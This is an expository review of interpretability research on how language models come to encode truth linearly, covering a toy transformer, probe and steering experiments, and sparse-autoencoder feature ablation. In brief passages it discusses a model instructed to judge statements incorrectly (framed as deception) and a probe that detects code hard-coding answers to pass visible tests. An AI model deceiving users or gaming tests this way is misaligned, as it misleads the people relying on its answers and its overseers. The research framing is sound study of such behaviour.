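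| Statement | Contribution to France, Italy, Paris score, Rome score | Length of the whole state | Position coordinate after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Italy Rome | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| France Rome | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Italy Paris | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 1.73 | 0.58 |

Before normalisation, no hyperplane can separate the true statements from the false ones. Each state is a vector for the subject plus a vector for the attribute, so the midpoint of the two true states is also the midpoint of the two false states. XOR was inseparable in the four-point network for the same reason.

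Normalisation removes the obstacle to linear separation because the false states are longer. Every state starts with a position coordinate of 1, and dividing by the state's length reduces it to 0.71 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones. A threshold halfway between these values has a margin of about 0.065. Ravfogel and colleagues' theorem gives a margin of 0.149 for these weights, which is too high because the proof omits the factor of one half from averaging two tokens. The error affects only the size of the margin.

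The same cancellation improves the prediction at the second subject. With these weights, the correct second attribute scores 0.27 after a true statement, and no other attribute scores close to that. After a false statement, it scores 0.24 and ties with the first subject's correct attribute, so the prediction is less confident.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the network as using the linear separation to adjust its confidence, which seems too strong for this simplest version. Their proof separates the statements by the position coordinate, but the output layer gives that coordinate a weight of zero, so changing it after normalisation would leave every prediction the same. The confidence depends on the length of the state before normalisation and on the scores that do not cancel, so a probe along the position coordinate detects a by-product of that computation.

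### Memorising first, separating later

The parts of W appear in a consistent order during training. The network first learns to map subjects to their correct attributes, then learns the two subtractions, and finally learns to map attributes back to subjects. In a simplified version without positions, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large steps of gradient descent produce this structure. The structure appears even if every training statement is true.

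They then trained all the parameters, including attention, of a one-layer network with a 256-dimensional hidden state. The data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the examples were true. Within about 1,000 batches the network had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false statement. Truth became linearly decodable only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after false statements. This timing is better evidence than a probe score alone that the encoding of truth is connected to behaviour. The probe worked only on the normalised state, as the simpler version predicts.

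The separation was imperfect, with an average AUC of 0.91 at the end of training. It also depended on the network having enough dimensions for the number of subjects. With 512 subjects, the AUC was 0.92 in a 64-dimensional network but 0.51 in a 32-dimensional one. With 4,096 subjects, the AUC in the 64-dimensional network fell to 0.75.

Contrary to a prediction of the simpler version, no truth signal appeared in the fully trained network when every training statement was true, because its attention learned to ignore the first statement. The signal still emerged when 99.9% of the statements were true.

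To move closer to ordinary language, Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts with false alternatives. They joined the sentences in pairs, with both true or both false. These networks had up to nine layers and included MLPs, which the toy model lacks, but they still memorised first and separated true from false later. Each network learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment couldn't show whether one direction would separate true from false across different kinds of fact.

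### Checks in pretrained models

If the hypothesis is right, false statements in a prompt should make a language model less likely to complete the next statement correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in LLaMA3-8B with 128 sets of sentences about the languages people speak. The probability of the correct language was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but a model without a general truth signal could get the same result by tracking only whether recent sentences about languages were reliable.

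They also tested whether a truth direction affects the model's answers. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. At layer 11, they added three times the difference between the average true state and the average false state to every token's hidden state. The correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. This is evidence that the model uses something along that direction. They compared the edited runs with unedited ones. The evidence would have been stronger if they had also compared them with runs that had equally large edits in random directions.

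Neither test shows how the truth signal develops, so the researchers examined saved versions of another language model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of its training. Each prompt contained four statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. The entropy gap in the table is how much more spread out the model's prediction was after false statements than after true ones. The probe used the hidden state to classify the context as true or false.

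| Training step | Correct completions | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.217 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see something like the two phases here, though they acknowledge that the second is more gradual and starts before memorisation is complete. The phases hardly separate. By step 10,000, correct completions had reached 63% of their final rate, and the probe had already made about half of its final improvement over chance. The researchers suggest that the reason is continual exposure to new facts, which could blur the two phases even if each fact still goes through both. Testing that would require following facts separately.

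The experimenters found no evidence that layer normalisation makes truth separable in Pythia, where the signal grew gradually over many layers. The pretrained models therefore share some of the toy transformer's behaviour, but its mechanism has not been confirmed in them. The experimenters also did not alter a large model's training data to see whether the truth signal weakens when false statements no longer occur together. They present the toy transformer as showing one possible way a truth direction could arise, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

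### Splitting a truth probe into features

Steering along a whole direction can't show which parts of it matter. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to identify those parts in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to label factual statements "True" or "False" incorrectly. Their probe was the general truth direction t_G from Bürger and colleagues, which separated true from false statements at layer 20 with an AUC of 0.98.

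They used a sparse autoencoder, as Engels and colleagues had done to find the circles of days and months, to split each hidden state into features, which are vectors from a dictionary of 16,384. Each feature's activation measures how strongly it is present. They ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how much a small change in each activation would alter the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

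To test the features, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted the contributions of 16 at a time from the hidden state and let the model continue.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
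| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The model always gave a valid answer, so the changes didn't mean it had stopped working. When the experimenters chose features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, removing features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, while removing the same number of features that only the probe ranked highly changed 8.5%. The difference between the two groups was smaller on these new statements.

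The fourth row helps explain why alignment had a weak effect. A feature can point along the probe and still contribute little to its reading if it is rarely active. The features in that row came from a method that uses both alignment and activation, and only three of the 16 were also among the most aligned. The OLS probes in the Mess3 transformer had a related problem, since their largest weights fell on components that hardly varied.

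The study's title therefore overstates its main result. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the decodable direction did affect behaviour in this case, but the study failed to find the responsible features from the probe's weights alone.

Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that the 16 features high in both rankings account for two thirds of the direction's effect. The probe's readings make this doubtful, because removing those features changes the reading by only about 5%, while removing the whole direction eliminates it. Most of the features' effect probably comes from parts of their vectors that don't lie along the probe's direction. Removing a larger set of 54 such features changed 26.9% of answers, more than removing the whole direction did, which also suggests that removing them affects more than the probe's direction.

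In a separate test on 800 statements, removing features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This imbalance is partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements. About 12% of its "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of its "False" answers. The model had been instructed to judge the statements incorrectly but still got 40% right, so the experiment provides little evidence about consistent deception. Removing the features lowered its accuracy to 33%.

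The main results come from one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder. Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method in Qwen3-8B on a second probe, which detects code that passes visible tests by hard-coding the answers. The autoencoder preserved only 26% of that probe's signal. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed states but almost none on the original ones. Researchers need to check that the autoencoder's features capture what the probe detects before they interpret such an experiment.

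### Does the architecture make features linear?

Small networks would be a better guide to large ones if the same architectural constraint shaped both. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that transformers have such a constraint. A transformer of any width reads its residual stream linearly in at least two places: the unembedding and the part of each attention head that determines what information the head copies from one token to another.

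They call a feature communicable if it occurs in more than one context and a linear readout can recover its value in all of them. Let W be the matrix that reads the hidden state h, and let φ be the weights that recover the feature from Wh. The reading is

φ·(Wh) = w·h, where w = Wᵀφ.

If two hidden states have the same feature value, they must have the same w·h, so their difference is perpendicular to w. The linear readout therefore uses the same direction for the feature in every context.

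This is correct, but most of the conclusion follows from the definition, which assumes that a communicable feature is linearly decodable. The argument extends an earlier point about XOR, that a network's own answer must be separable in the layer that feeds a linear readout. It doesn't show that a transformer will make any particular variable communicable.

Saurez and colleagues also give a plausible reason, based on capacity, to expect directions. A model might have 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,000 dimensions, so it can't give each token a direction perpendicular to all the others. It can instead build tokens from shared features, such as one for mammals, and keep these in superposition if they are sparse. But the pentagon also had a direction for each of its sparse features, and some combinations of features still made those features inseparable.

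One experiment tested the role of the readout by replacing a small transformer's linear unembedding with an MLP. The network learned division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 matters, and solved about 95% of new problems. A linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20% accuracy. The probe did succeed in some runs, where the network arranged the numbers in a circle.

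The experiment is good evidence that a nonlinear readout allows representations that a linear probe can't fully decode. But the layers of an ordinary transformer also contain MLPs, which read the residual stream through many nonlinear neurons. Such representations can therefore also occur in the middle of a standard model, as they could for "country" in the puzzle network. Saurez and colleagues exclude features that work through nonlinear gating, such as ones that determine which tokens a head attends to, but MLPs seem to be at least as important an exception.

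The study's evidence from language models doesn't depend on this theorem. Saurez and colleagues took the hidden state for a word such as "France" as a direction and used it to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, the best attention head picked the right country out of five 83% of the time, and the right emotion out of six 52% of the time. Nobody fitted the directions to the descriptions, so memorisation by a probe can't explain these scores. But choosing the best of the model's many heads inflates them somewhat. In GPT-2 Small, the best head scored only 38% on countries.

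### What changes at scale

A wide layer makes a high probe score less informative for variables that an untrained network preserves. This is a smaller problem for truth, because random weights contain no information about which city is in which country. The toy transformer had no truth signal when it was too narrow, so a negative result from a very small network would be weak evidence about a large one.

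Language models also don't learn every fact. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that a truth direction in small language models separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.795 on CounterFact and 0.656 on TruthfulQA, whose questions are more ambiguous. For facts the models hadn't learned, the states for true and false statements overlapped. This fits the account from the toy transformer, in which a network must retrieve the correct attribute before it can detect a mismatch. But the datasets differ in more than how well the models learned the answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of knowledge.

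In the toy transformer, the experimenters know every variable, and "true" means that an attribute is the usual one for its subject. In ordinary text, a false belief can be more common than the fact. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests this difference with prompts whose examples are obviously true or false, followed by surprising truths and common misconceptions. During training, the models alternated between following what is true and what sounds true. These tests measured answers rather than hidden states, but they give reason to doubt that a direction fitted to obvious statements must represent truth. It could represent plausibility instead, because obvious statements would get almost the same labels either way.

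Other features can also be correlated with truth. In the toy setup, the wrong attributes are random, so wording alone doesn't predict whether a statement is true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how well wording predicts the labels in published truth datasets by training a classifier on the text without using a language model. The classifier does little better than guessing on most of them. For example, after training on statements about cities and their negations, it scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish translations. The published probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on those statements, which wording can't explain.

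Wording may explain part of the failure to transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements. A wording classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The published probe for Llama-2-13B scored 0.07 on the same transfer, almost as if it too had learned which numbers tend to come first in true statements. The Llama-2-70B probe scored 0.55, close to chance. So a truth direction that works well on one pair of datasets can follow a correlated feature on another.

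Probe results depend on the layer, so a negative result at one layer can mislead, as it would have for "country" in the puzzle network. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts were nearly perfect by the early or middle layers, whereas probes for arithmetic and for counting cities in a list became accurate only in much later layers. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions they found. In Gemma-2-2B, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) finds that truthfulness is clearest in the middle of the network, while toxicity and sentiment develop later.

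The unembedding can't directly explain separability in those middle layers. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) reports that on three text-classification tasks, linear separability peaked in the early to middle layers, but hidden states aligned with the answers' unembedding directions only in the final layers. Attention heads may provide the linear readout that Saurez and colleagues' argument requires, but researchers would have to identify which heads read the feature.

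In a deeper network, a direction can also be used at one layer and unused at another. The position coordinate has no effect in the one-layer toy because only the output layer follows it, but in a deeper network any later layer could use it. In four of five three-layer versions of the toy, the network computed the truth of the first statement at that statement's attribute, and a later layer copied the result to the second subject. Editing the first attribute's state after that copy would leave the prediction unchanged, even though the network had used the truth signal there one layer earlier.
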